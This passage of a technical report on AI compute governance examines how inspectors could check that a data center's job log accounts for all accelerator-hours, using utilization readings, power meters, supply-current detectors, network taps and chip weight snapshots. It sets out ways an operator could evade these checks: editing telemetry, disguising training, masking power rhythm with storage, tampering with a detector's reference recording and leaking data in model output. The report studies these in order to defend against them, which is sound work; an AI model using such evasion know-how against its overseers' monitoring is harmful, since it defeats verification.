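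The ledger counts a logged job's hours as explained because the formula's error can be large. If every job in the example month ran at 37 percent and the inspector assumed 50, the formula would leave about 1,510,000 hours unaccounted for, seven times the remainder of 212,800. It is best to use the ledger only to check whether the log omits hours, and the formula only to check whether a job's declared purpose is plausible.

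### Who collects the readings

Utilization readings pass through the operator's own software before an inspector sees them. Omnia's *DCGM Metrics*, the documentation for one monitoring system, describes collecting them from the GPU driver on each node, every 10 seconds by default. In NVIDIA's recommended design for AI data centers, a program on each node sends the readings to a central gateway, which filters and samples them before sending them to storage. The operator's administrators control the driver, the program, the gateway and the storage, and could change the readings at any of these points.

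Readings can also go missing for ordinary reasons. NVIDIA's monitoring software can't read the detailed counters while a developer is using certain other tools to study a program, so administrators pause it. The readings for every GPU it monitors on that node then stay blank until someone resumes monitoring. If the storage system turns these blanks into zeros, a busy accelerator will look idle. Some GPUs can't measure all the counters at once, so the software switches between them, and it returns false zeros if administrators request readings too often. The inspector should ask for the original readings and give blank periods their own line in the ledger instead of accepting them as idle time.

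Counters on newer GPUs catch short bursts of activity between readings, but they don't remove the dependence on the operator. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes these counters, which accumulate continuously and have been available on NVIDIA GPUs since the Hopper generation. Users can't access the raw counts directly and get only the percentages that NVIDIA's software calculates from them.

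Agreement between the job log and the readings is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, especially if the monitoring system gets its job numbers from Slurm. Comparing the two can reveal mistakes and catch an employee or intruder who doesn't control the monitoring. But if the operator wants to hide work, the same administrators can edit both. They would have to keep their changes consistent across thousands of accelerators and with network and storage records, which gives them many chances to make a mistake. The test with a known load shows only that the readings were accurate while the inspector was watching.

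## Can physical measurements reveal work that the log omits?

Utilization readings pass through software that the operator controls, but an electricity meter on a server's supply measures power independently of that software. Baker and colleagues propose putting meters on the power distribution units that feed the servers and using the readings to count active accelerator-hours. In the example cluster, an inspector could use these meters to check the 742,960 hours of idle time in the ledger and learn whether the 30 unregistered nodes ran at all.

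### Counting active hours from the power supply

Accelerators draw far more power when working than when idle. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured an idle NVIDIA A100 in several states and recorded between 63 and 96 watts, with the highest reading just after a heavy program had finished. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), by the same authors, puts a fully loaded A100 at about 370 watts. Eight idle A100s would therefore draw roughly 500 to 770 watts, and eight busy ones almost 3,000. A power meter would also measure the draw of the server's processors, memory and fans, but a difference of more than 2,000 watts should still be obvious.

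A server with only one busy accelerator is harder to recognize. One busy A100 and seven cold ones draw about 810 watts, just 40 more than eight that have recently finished work, and changes in fan speed could hide that difference. A server meter therefore counts node-hours well but accelerator-hours less well.

Finer measurements need more equipment. Heidelberg University's *System-Level Power Profiling for AI Workloads at ESAIL* describes a board that sits between a server's power supply and its components and separately measures the power drawn by the GPU, the CPU and the motherboard. The board is as big as a standard motherboard, so fitting one to each of 1,250 servers would take a lot of work. Baker and colleagues think that precise readings for each accelerator may require redesigning servers to put a sensor between every chip and its power supply.

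An inspector who only wants to count hours doesn't need a very accurate meter, because a server drawing 3,000 watts would still look busy if the meter read 5 percent low. Power that bypasses the meter is a bigger problem. If the 30 unregistered nodes ran from a hidden cable, the count could miss up to 172,800 accelerator-hours. An extra, unmetered cable to a metered server would lower that server's reading, perhaps enough to make it look idle when it was busy.

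The inspector could compare the server meters with a meter on the building's main supply. The 30 nodes need about 290 kilowatts, out of roughly 12 megawatts for the whole cluster. But the main supply also powers the cooling, whose power use varies with the weather, so she might not notice a 2.4 percent discrepancy.

Nodes powered by a generator on the site wouldn't affect the main meter, but they would leave other traces. Running 30 of them for a month would take tens of thousands of liters of diesel, and their heat would have to leave the building. Baker and colleagues suggest inspecting for hidden cables and unmetered generators, and checking whether the power readings are plausible given the cooling equipment, the electrical equipment and the heat the site gives off.

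Someone could also tamper with a meter so that it reads low. Baker and colleagues propose tamper-evident packaging and video cameras. They want readings at frequent or random times, so that an operator can't slow the chips just before each one. Operators worry that a meter might contain spying equipment. Following IAEA practice, inspectors could read the meters' records on site under the owner's supervision, and the owner could take apart a random sample of meters to check for unauthorized functions.

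### Jobs that hold more hours than they need

A perfect count of active hours could still miss undeclared work done inside a logged job. Suppose a job held 2,000 accelerators for three weeks and kept them all busy. The log and the meter readings would match even if a third of that time went to work that the operator never declared. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) distinguishes the amount of compute a customer uses from the kind of work the compute is used for. The same accelerators might spend the same period on one large training run, on several small ones, or on serving a model to users.

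Baker and colleagues use two measures to check whether a job needed its hours. MFU counts only the operations that the model requires, while hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) also counts repeated operations. Suppose a chip can perform at most 1,000 trillion operations per second. If it executes 600 trillion per second, of which 200 trillion repeat earlier calculations to save memory, its HFU is 60 percent and its MFU is 40 percent.

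They describe three ways to do the accounting:

| Option | Total that the inspector measures | Part that declared work explains |
|---|---|---|
| A. Assume efficient execution | Active accelerator-hours | Declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × MFU) |
| B. Estimate hardware operations | Operations executed, estimated from power and other measurements | Declared operations × (HFU ÷ MFU) |
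| C. Match physical signatures | Active accelerator-hours | Hours in which the measurements fit the pattern expected of a verified job |

All three depend on checking the declared work separately (subgoal 1.A), because overstating the number of operations would make hours the job never needed look necessary. The inspector could calculate the number from the model, data and code, or rerun parts of the job and count the operations.

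An inspector can combine option C with either A or B, but A and B conflict for training. A cautious inspector using A assumes that the operator made MFU as high as possible, which in training often involves repeating calculations, while one using B assumes that the operator repeated nothing.

### Option A: assume efficient execution

Suppose the operator declares a training run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations, on accelerators with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ per hour. If the inspector assumes an MFU of 50 percent, the run explains

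3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (3.6 × 10¹⁸ × 0.5) ≈ 1.67 million accelerator-hours.

Now suppose the power meters show 2.0 million active hours. The extra 333,000 could be hidden work. At the same efficiency, they would be enough for another 6 × 10²³ operations, a fifth as many as in the declared run. But the declared run alone would also have taken 2.0 million hours at an MFU of 42 percent, and the inspector can't tell from the calculation which of these happened.

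| Assumed MFU | Hours explained | Hours left out of 2.0 million |
|---|---|---|
| 42% | 1,984,000 | 16,000 |
| 50% | 1,667,000 | 333,000 |
| 60% | 1,389,000 | 611,000 |

Assuming low utilization gives honest operators leeway, but it also lets dishonest ones hide more work. If the operator can reach 60 percent utilization, the run needs only 1,389,000 hours, but an inspector who assumes 50 percent will accept 1,667,000. The operator could use the other 278,000 hours for something else without creating a discrepancy in the account.

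Baker and colleagues suggest basing the estimate on what similar jobs have achieved on similar clusters, or on a theoretical model of the job. They expect substantial uncertainty either way. The inspector could also rerun part of the training and time it. A result near 42 percent would support the honest explanation, but only weakly if the operator controlled the speed of the rerun.

The peak rate also needs checking because it depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. Kimpson, Baker and Graham quote NVIDIA's figures for the A100: 312 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit integers. If the example training had used a format twice as fast, it would have needed only 833,000 hours at the same MFU. The manufacturer might also understate the peak to help an operator in its own country. Baker and colleagues propose comparing the chips with known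 reference chips, or removing a chip's layers one at a time and scanning them.

### Option B: estimate operations from energy

Option B avoids having to guess how efficiently the job ran. The inspector estimates the number of operations the hardware executed from the energy it used:

hardware operations = ∫ power(t) × operations per joule(t) dt

The inspector then compares this with the declared operations, after allowing for repeats. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run that declared 10²⁵ operations but executed 1.5 × 10²⁵. If the inspector allowed no repeats, a third of the executed operations would be unexplained, even though the operator was honest. If she allowed 1.5 executed operations for each declared one and the operator had repeated nothing, 5 × 10²⁴ operations of other work could fit within the allowance.

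Baker and colleagues propose that the parties agree on a maximum ratio of HFU to MFU. Banning repeats altogether would make training much less efficient. Serving a model normally involves no repeats, so option B suits it better.

The number of operations per joule is harder to find. It depends on the number format, the values being multiplied, how far the data travels, and the clock speed. Operations per second rise in proportion to clock speed, but power rises faster. Baker and colleagues think the inspector might end up with several possible operation counts, such as one if the chip was training a model and another if it was serving one. The operator would then have to show the results of one of these workloads.

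Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured the energy per operation on an A100 and found that it ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a factor of about 25. The number format accounted for most of the range. Even with the format fixed at 16 bits, the energy ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, so the same electricity could power about twice as many operations in one case as in another.

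From these measurements they calculated β, the largest amount of hidden computation that a power meter can't rule out. They express it as a fraction of what the machine could have done in the same period in the declared number format. Hidden work needs both energy and time on the machine, and whichever runs out first sets the limit:

energy limit = h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_hidden + ΔP ÷ (r_hidden × F)

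time limit = (1 − h) × g

Here h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses. A declared operation uses between r_low and r_high of energy, and a hidden one uses at least r_hidden. ΔP is the uncertainty in the power the machine draws for anything other than calculations, and F is the machine's peak rate of operations. The factor g allows for hidden work in a faster number format.

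With the A100's values, the energy limit is 2.14h + 0.26 and the time limit is 2 − 2h. The limits are equal when h is 0.42, which gives the worst case, β = 1.16. β can exceed 1 because 8-bit operations run at twice the peak rate of 16-bit ones.

This worst case assumes that every uncertainty favors the cheat at once, which may be impossible on a real machine. The researchers tested this by making pairs of runs that used the same total energy, with extra computation in one run of each pair. They added as much as 0.41 of the machine's capacity. The true limit for a meter combined with a check of the number format therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

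More information narrows the range. In this table, each row keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| What the inspector knows or assumes | Worst-case β |
|---|---|
| Total energy and the declared work's number format | 1.16 |
| The declared work's energy cost, from rerunning it at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden operations cost at least as much as those in two language-model workloads that the researchers measured | 0.071 |
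| The chip's background power is that of a chip in use, not a cold one | 0.059 |

β drops to 0.34 only with an independent reading of the clock speed, and no method for getting one is ready for use. Without that reading, β stays near 1 even after a rerun. The 0.071 figure depends on an assumption about what someone cheating would want to compute, which no meter can confirm.

If 0.059 applied to the example cluster, it would correspond to about 425,000 accelerator-hours, twice the ledger's remainder of 212,800. The comparison is rough because the researchers tested individual A100s and have no version of the formula for a whole facility. They also read the energy from the chip's own counter, whereas an external meter would include cooling and power supply losses, which would make β larger. Total energy is therefore a poor way to find a few percent of missing work.

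### Option C: match each workload's signature

Two programs can use the same energy in an hour but draw it in different patterns. The inspector could record how a declared workload behaves and count later hours as explained if their measurements match. Baker and colleagues suggest using patterns in power draw or data traffic, which the inspector could record by running the work on similar hardware it controls or predict from a model of the workload. They warn that someone might fit more work into the same pattern, which still needs testing.

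An alternative is to train a classifier on examples of training and other work, then use it to label unknown measurements. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the auxiliary power cable of one NVIDIA H200 NVL. They recorded 17 models during inference (answering requests) and three kinds of training, with ten separate runs of each combination, plus 25 non-AI workloads. The probe responds only to changes in current, so it can't replace an energy meter, but it can follow changes lasting less than a millionth of a second.

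*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports that a classifier was 97 percent accurate on model families it had not seen before. It was less reliable on new recordings. Kimpson ran two published versions of it on his own recordings from an H200 NVL. One missed every part of a hidden training run. The other, whose training examples included disguised work, found that run but also labeled all the declared prompt reading as training.

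Kimpson tried the signature approach instead. His detector learned only what declared work looked like and raised an alarm when the current looked different. This suits a check for completeness because the inspector doesn't have to foresee every kind of work the log might omit.

### The supply-current experiment

Kimpson recorded the current drawn by one H200 NVL for 23.4 hours, in 62 runs on several days. All the AI work used one small language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work consisted of idling, reading prompts and generating replies.

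He divided the recordings into five-second windows and described each with 25 features of how the current varied. An algorithm called an isolation forest scored how much each window differed from the declared work. He set the threshold so that 5 percent of windows from separate recordings of declared work would exceed it. An alarm required three of five consecutive windows to exceed the threshold.

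The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. He then ran it continuously on a separate day's recordings, in which he had hidden 192 episodes of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, among declared inference. The recording cut four episodes short, and the detector detected the other 188 with a median delay of 3.0 seconds.

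In 47 of those episodes, an alarm was already on when the training began. Kimpson counted these as detections only in recordings where the alarm had been mostly off between episodes, and he left them out of the median delay.

| Work on the test day | Time monitored | Alarms | 95% upper bound on alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating replies | 28.5 minutes | 0 | 6.3 per hour |
| Idle | 8.35 hours | 1 | 0.6 per hour |
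| Undeclared work that wasn't AI | 57 minutes | 4, covering 99.8% of the time | 9.6 per hour |

The four alarms during non-AI work were correct because the operator hadn't declared that work. That leaves one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. A large cluster would have thousands of monitors, so even a low rate would produce many false alarms. The ledger shows an average of about 1,000 idle accelerators. At one false alarm per 8.35 hours each, their monitors would produce about 120 an hour. An estimate from a single alarm is very uncertain, but inspectors clearly couldn't visit after every alarm.

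The detector also depends on a good reference recording. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference, an alarm was on for 99.97 percent of idle time. He calls this a loud failure, because the inspector would soon notice it.

A detector is more dangerous when it fails silently. In one test, Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings used to train the detector on normal activity but kept it in the recordings used to set its alarm threshold. The detector then scored idling as so unusual that the threshold ended up above the scores for hidden training. As a result, it missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no alarms on the declared work.

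Training during the reference recording had a similar effect. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the about 28 minutes of recordings used to set the detector's threshold. The detector then missed the entire disguised run that most resembled declared work, and the added training caused no false alarms that might have warned the inspector. The detector still flagged more than 99 percent of undisguised training, so a simple test would have suggested that it was working.

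Inspectors would therefore need to witness the reference recording and make sure that nothing else ran at the time. The recording should also cover several days, because in a smaller check, a reference from a single session led to 29 percent of reply generation from other days being wrongly flagged. Kimpson recommends testing the detector with known training that looks as much like the declared work as possible.

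An alarm doesn't prove that anyone trained a model. The detector also flagged runs that did the calculations for training but threw away every update to the model. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation but may have an innocent explanation.

Nobody knows yet how well this would work on a real cluster. Kimpson tested one probe on one accelerator, and the disguises didn't adapt to the detector. The probe also didn't measure the current the GPU drew through its motherboard slot. A company that serves many models would have to record every declared workload, and Kimpson did not test how the reference would grow with the number of workloads.

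### One meter for a whole data center

Installing a probe on each of 10,000 accelerators would be expensive. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson and colleagues studied what a single meter on a building's power supply could detect. Accelerators training a model together alternate between calculating and exchanging results, typically about once a second. They draw less power during each exchange, so the building's total power rises and falls at the same frequency. That frequency drifts as chips warm up or slow down, so the researchers tracked it with the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the most likely sequence of frequencies in noisy data.

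On simulated data, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. This required a meter that took at least two readings a second and averaged each over no more than half a second. One-second averages cut detection to 32 percent because they smooth out a one-second cycle.

The researchers also tested eight ways to disguise a run. Within a day, the method still caught 87 percent of runs that used the most effective disguise, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per run. In an experiment with a 30-million-parameter model, that disguise increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93 percent.

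Other work can have a similar rhythm, and the researchers mention groups of servers that only read prompts, large batches of test questions, and programs unrelated to AI. On a real A100, the chip's power management produced a signal in the frequency range they were searching. An inspector could list such signals for each site but would need access to the hardware to identify them.

Energy storage could also hide the rhythm. Data centers may install it simply because large swings in demand cause problems for the electricity grid. If the storage charges when the accelerators use less power and discharges when they use more, a meter on the grid side records an almost constant load. The inspector would need a meter between the storage and the accelerators, or one on the storage itself, which would charge and discharge at the same rhythm.

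The hidden training run in the simulation was large, accounting for 90 percent of the peak power that the model assigned to AI work. Smaller training runs were part of the normal background. A run on 50 of the example cluster's 1,250 nodes would account for only about 4 percent of the power, and the study doesn't show that one meter could detect it. Even if the meter detected the run's rhythm, the inspector would need other measurements to calculate the accelerator-hours missing from the log.

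## Can inspectors check completeness without relying on the scheduler?

A power meter can show that accelerators were busy while Slurm listed them as idle, but inspectors would still want to know what the accelerators were computing. Two designs would record the work without relying on Slurm. One records the data that enters and leaves the cluster, and the other makes each accelerator log its own work. Neither depends on how a job started, so a program that an administrator launched over SSH would leave the same kind of record as a Slurm job.

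### Recording traffic at the boundary

A network tap is a device that copies the traffic passing through a cable. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting one on every link between a cluster and the outside world. They leave the much faster links between the servers inside the cluster untapped. Their "Secure Gateway Device" would handle a user's question to an AI model as follows:

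1. The question arrives in encrypted form. The data center's gateway decrypts it and passes it to the device in small units called packets.
2. The device replaces details that have nothing to do with the content, such as port numbers, with random values. It also sends the packets on at fixed times. Otherwise, an operator could use those details or the timing to carry hidden information.
3. The device reduces the content of each group of packets to a hash, the same kind of short fingerprint that a digital signature uses.
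4. It sends the hashes, and nothing else, to the inspector. The operator and the inspector each note when every hash arrives.
5. The question goes on to the servers, and the model's reply passes through the device on its way out. The operator keeps a full copy of the content in both directions.

If the data center also encrypts its internal traffic, the device hashes the encrypted version and the operator keeps the keys.

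The operator might worry that the inspector's equipment is sending out trade secrets along with the hashes. The design includes an optical splitter, essentially two glass fibers fused together, which gives the operator a copy of everything the inspector receives. The operator can calculate the hashes from its own records and check that they match the copy. Both parties contribute to the random values in step 2. Each commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two, so neither controls the result.

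Hashes can reveal content if each one covers too little of it. AI models generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a typical model uses about 200,000 different tokens. If each hash covered one token in a predictable format, the inspector could calculate all 200,000 possible hashes and find the token that matched. Hashing 100 packets together makes such guessing impractical.

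### Matching the traffic to declared work

Later, perhaps after months, the inspector can choose some of the hashes at random and ask the operator for the content behind them. The operator sends the content to a secure facility that both parties control, so the inspector never reads it. The facility checks that the content produces the same hash, then reruns the declared model to see whether it gives the same reply.

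Suppose each hash covers 150 packets of one token each. Two questions produce replies of 120 and 70 tokens that leave the cluster one after the other. The first hash covers the whole first reply and 30 tokens of the second. If the inspector chooses that hash, the operator has to supply both questions, and the facility has to reproduce those 150 packets exactly. With larger groups, the parties would store fewer hashes but rerun more work for each check, up to a whole month's work if one hash covered a month's traffic.

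The operator can't substitute more innocent content afterwards, because finding different content with the same hash is practically impossible. The operator also doesn't know in advance which hashes the inspector will choose. If 0.1 percent of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of including at least one false record, however large the cluster is.

### Storage, speed and cost

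Cankaya and colleagues estimate the amount of data for 100,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second. The last column shows their figures scaled down to the example cluster.

| Quantity | 100,000 GPUs | Example cluster, 10,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens leaving per second | 200 million | 20 million |
| Outgoing data per second | 40 gigabytes | 4 gigabytes |
| Hashes that the inspector stores per year | 200 petabytes | 20 petabytes |
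| Content that the operator stores per year | 1,260 petabytes | 126 petabytes |
| Hard drives for the operator's content | €22.5 million | €2.25 million |

A petabyte is a million gigabytes. These figures are deliberately pessimistic because they assume a separate hash for every token and about 200 bytes of packaging around each one. Hashing 100 packets together would reduce the example cluster's hashes to 0.2 petabytes a year. But the price covers only the drives, not the servers that run them or any backup copies. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this price is less than 1 percent of the cost of a data center of that size.

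Nobody has built the device. The researchers simulated it in Python, and the simulation processed about 39 megabits a second. A typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. They argue that faster versions of the parts already exist. Other researchers have used a programmable network switch to clean up packets at 100 gigabits a second. Twelve hashing circuits could process about 410 gigabits a second, enough for the outgoing traffic of all 100,000 GPUs, and would take up 13 percent of a configurable chip that costs around $4,000.

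Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a comparatively small amount for parts. Speed therefore looks like a solvable problem. It is harder to know whether the device would withstand a government's attempts to defeat it, and the researchers call for specialists to try to break it.

### What the traffic implies about work inside

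The taps are meant to make undeclared computation useless by keeping its results from leaving the cluster unnoticed, though they don't stop the computation itself. If an operator secretly trained a model, copying it out would create traffic that no declared work explained. If the operator kept the model inside and used it to answer customers' questions, rerunning the declared model wouldn't reproduce the replies. But an operator could still hide information in ordinary model output, because inspectors have to tolerate the small differences that reruns may produce. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in under three days. More exact reruns would reduce the leak.

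They also argue that if the facility can reproduce enough of the traffic, the operator "would not have had the time and free computational resources" for hidden work. This is a form of compute accounting that uses traffic instead of the job log, and it works only if the declared work uses nearly all of the cluster's capacity.

Suppose 200 nodes of the example cluster spent the month serving a model, and each of their 1,600 accelerators could produce 2,000 tokens a second. At full capacity they would have sent out 8.3 trillion tokens. If the recorded traffic contains 6.2 trillion and every check succeeds, it accounts for about 75 percent of the nodes' 1,152,000 accelerator-hours. The accelerators may have been idle for the other 288,000 hours, because demand falls at night, or they may have been doing work whose results stayed inside the cluster, and the traffic would look the same in either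 case.

Training is even harder to check from outside. The design focuses on models that serve outside customers and so send out a steady stream of tokens. But the researcher's 128 accelerators could run for 42 hours and send out only the finished model. Boundary traffic therefore can't show whether the ledger's 742,960 idle hours were really idle. Cankaya and colleagues say their device needs to be combined with measurements of compute use, such as those from taps on the internal network. Power meters would also help.

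The conclusion about hours also holds only if the operator keeps the recorded content for as long as the agreement requires and reruns reproduce the original output almost exactly. Most importantly, the tapped cables have to be the only way data can enter or leave. One unmonitored cable or radio link would make the whole record unreliable, so guards and inspections have to rule these out.

The device would cover the 30 unregistered nodes if they sat behind it, since it records all traffic and doesn't need a list of nodes. A cluster in another building sends nothing through those cables. Cankaya and colleagues exclude hidden clusters (subgoal 2.B) from their design for this reason, and inspectors would need another way to find them.

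### MIRI's system design

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* makes network taps part of a larger system for two rival states that distrust each other's chips and software. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, published this working draft by Cankaya in 2026. Cankaya also led the fingerprinting study, so the draft isn't an independent assessment of the taps.

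For model serving, the draft proposes drawing the boundary around groups of a few hundred accelerators instead of a whole data center. With 400 in each group, the example cluster would have 25 separately monitored groups. The taps would then also record results passed between groups, and the inspector could tell which group did the work.

Large training runs don't fit inside such small groups. For these runs, the boundary might have to enclose the whole cluster, or inspectors might have to tap the internal network that accelerators use to exchange intermediate results. That network carries so much data that the taps would probably record only random samples.

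The operator can also provide a "manifest", a kind of job log that states which hashes belong to which piece of work. A program that bypasses Slurm leaves no gap in Slurm's log, but if it sends data across the boundary, it creates hashes that would be unexplained if the manifest left the program out.

Cankaya would carry out the checks inside the operator's own building, on at least three small clusters whose only outside connections are monitored. The operator, the inspector and a third party would each trust one of the clusters, and all three clusters would have to produce the same result before it left the room. A cluster large enough to rerun AI work needs ordinary accelerators, which the inspector may not trust. The draft's solution is to give those accelerators the inputs but not the output that the operator claims. A simpler, trusted device then compares the accelerators' output with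 the claimed output. An accelerator that had been tampered with couldn't just copy the claimed output, because it wouldn't have it.

The draft includes one tool that could help with idle hours. An inspector's device fills a server's memory and drives with random data, then requests randomly chosen pieces back within a strict time limit. If the server had kept something else in that space, it would have to fetch some of the random data from another machine, which takes measurably longer. Filling the working memory of a whole group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling the drives would take hours.

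An inspector could wipe the memory of nodes that Slurm lists as idle. A hidden training run would then lose its progress unless the operator had saved a copy elsewhere. Experiments with such wiping are at an early stage, and according to Cankaya, nobody has yet shown that a timing test over the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the three clusters. Such a proof shows that a computation produced a certain result without revealing its private inputs. In one published experiment, proving a single run of a 13-billion-parameter model took 803 seconds on an A100. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the version of the draft on the online forum LessWrong, calculates that at that speed, 100 GPUs in a fleet of 200,000 could check about 11,000 requests a day if they only produced proofs. A day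 without failures would show, with 95 percent confidence, that less than 0.028 percent of requests broke the rules. However, this limit applies only to recorded requests, so it doesn't cover accelerator-hours that produced none.

### Reruns, false alarms and distant data centers

One reader of the LessWrong version objected that exact reruns require every part of the software to behave identically each time, and that any update could break this. Cankaya replied that software for serving models normally gives identical results under fixed conditions, citing his own tests and the code of DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model. The reader accepted this for serving models but not for training, where each step depends on the ones before it.

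Cankaya agrees that training is a different problem. He suggests starting with served models and auditing finished models until methods for checking training are ready. But inspectors can audit a finished model only if they know it exists. An operator that trained a model in secret would presumably not hand it over, so these audits would miss the kind of work that completeness checks are meant to find.

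The draft suggests using "inspector agents", AI models that read the recorded content and judge whether it breaks the rules. Another reader, Fowler, expected these agents to flag so much harmless work that a cheating operator could persuade inspectors to ignore the alarms. The reader who had objected to exact reruns added that a cheating operator could keep its violations within the normal rate of false alarms, and complained that Cankaya hadn't answered Fowler's concern.

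The draft acknowledges that a failed check might mean cheating, a software error, or a cosmic ray that changed one bit. It calls for testing to establish the usual causes of false alarms, and for an agreed procedure to decide whether a failure was accidental or deliberate. It doesn't describe that procedure.

Fowler's objection is strongest for judgments about whether declared work follows the rules (subgoal 1.B). Completeness depends more on whether hashes and outputs match, which has a definite answer. But if honest errors kept 0.1 percent of records from reproducing, 3,200 checks would produce about three failures, as many as if the operator had falsified 0.1 percent of the records.

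Fowler also asked whether the system would forbid training one model across several data centers, since data leaving one site might be going to unmonitored chips. He suggested monitoring all the sites and checking that the hashes leaving one match those arriving at another. Cankaya called this a "tricky edge case" because such training moves a huge amount of data over links that are hard to secure. Inspectors could treat each site separately and sample the links at random, without the operator knowing which link they would check or when.

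He doesn't expect the problem to rule out the system, because he thinks future clusters will be large enough to train a model in one place. That may be true of companies that want efficiency, but it is less convincing for a government trying to hide a project, since Scher and Thiergart expect such a government to accept extra costs to split the work between sites.

Cankaya agreed with a further comment that the system fails if a government can build data centers the inspector doesn't know about. He called the problem very important but outside the draft's scope, and thought the solutions were more political than technical.

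### Chips that log their own work

The other design keeps the record inside the accelerators, where it can cover work whose results never leave the building. Shavit (2023) proposed it in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* as a way to enforce rules on large training runs.

Training gradually adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A large model has too many weights for one chip, so each chip holds a part with millions or billions of values. Different data or settings would almost certainly produce different values, so inspectors can identify a training run from even a part of its weights.

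In Shavit's proposal, the chip's firmware briefly freezes the chip at random moments and copies the weights from its memory to the operator's storage. The firmware then saves a hash of this snapshot on the chip, or signs the hash and sends it to a central server that the inspector trusts. The timing has to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could swap in different weights just before each snapshot. Snapshots also have to be infrequent, because the other chips in a training run may have to wait. Shavit's example uses one snapshot per chip every ten days on average, which gives a chip that trains for 30 days a 95 percent chance of recording at least one.

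For each training run, the operator keeps a "transcript" of the training data in order, the settings, and periodic copies of the weights. Inspectors choose chips at random and examine them on site or at a neutral location. They check each chip's serial number, collect the hashes of weight snapshots, and look for signs of tampering. The operator must then supply a transcript that explains each snapshot.

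To test a transcript, a cluster that both parties trust reruns short pieces of the training. It starts from one saved copy of the weights, Wᵢ, runs k training steps on the recorded data, and compares its result, W′ᵢ₊ₖ, with the next saved copy:

‖Wᵢ₊ₖ − W′ᵢ₊ₖ‖ < ε

The left side measures how far apart the two sets of weights are, and ε is a small tolerance for variation between runs. The test takes much less compute than repeating the whole run, but it isn't reliable yet. Researchers have produced false transcripts that passed earlier versions. Shavit's problem is harder than the one those versions addressed, because the operator knows the true transcript and may be willing to use more compute to produce a false one than the training itself took. He leaves finding a secure test as an open problem.

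If the test worked, it would catch training that Slurm did not record. An administrator who started a training run directly on a free node would create no job record, but the chips would still take snapshots. An operator that had not declared the run would have to either reveal it or fail to explain the weights in those snapshots.

### How many chips to inspect

Suppose 50 of the example cluster's nodes spent the month on an undeclared training run. Their 400 accelerators are 4 percent of the total, and each has a 95 percent chance of holding a snapshot, so a randomly chosen chip has a 3.8 percent chance of revealing the run. By Shavit's formula, inspecting s chips finds at least one snapshot with probability

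1 − (1 − 0.038)ˢ

which reaches 90 percent at 60 chips. Shavit counts only snapshots from after a run has exceeded its permitted size. A completeness check could count any snapshot that the operator can't explain, as this example does.

Catching a larger training run takes fewer inspections because the run uses more chips or lasts longer. For an operator with 100,000 H100s, Shavit estimates that catching a run the size of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would take 24,300 inspections a year. Catching a run about 30 times larger would take 771. Monitoring 10 million faster chips worldwide for runs of that larger size would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 active inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

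### Hours that the snapshots would not explain

The ledger has to account for every accelerator-hour, but Shavit's chips record only training. The same accelerators can also run climate models and other programs that have no weights to record, and the firmware has no simple way to detect which kind of program is running. Shavit therefore expects some chips to be exempt from logging, including some for education and small research projects. The guarantee then applies only to the chips that the operator lets inspectors monitor. He hopes inspectors could persuade operators to include more chips over time.

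He also mentions that every chip could save snapshots of its memory and code, regardless of what it was running, so that inspectors could identify the work later. This would be more useful for compute accounting, because snapshots at random moments are a random sample of accelerator-hours. The example cluster would take about 30,000 a month, each representing 240 accelerator-hours. If the chips also recorded when they were idle, the ledger's remainder of 212,800 hours should appear as roughly 890 unexplained snapshots. Inspectors would need the hashes from all the chips, so each chip would have to send its hashes to the central server.

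### Later work on chips that report on themselves

Shavit's firmware runs on the chip it monitors. A later proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), would use a separate processor to monitor each accelerator and check its work against agreed rules, which the parties could update after installing the hardware. A secure enclosure would protect the hardware from tampering. James Petrie and Onni Aarne set out the idea in a three-part series in 2025. Petrie has also proposed building a monitor into the accelerator's memory, where it could observe the data going in and out.

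Either kind of monitor could cover computation that boundary taps miss. But two rival states would have to trust it, and the chip's manufacturer might be helping one of them. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey which concluded that no single way of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker. Some alterations don't change the chip's layout and are nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope.

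Cankaya therefore recommends that the field put a very low priority on developing AI chips that both sides trust. He notes that researchers in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build such trusted electronics, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. New AI hardware also takes years to reach data centers, and he wants a system that inspectors could install on existing hardware within weeks or months.

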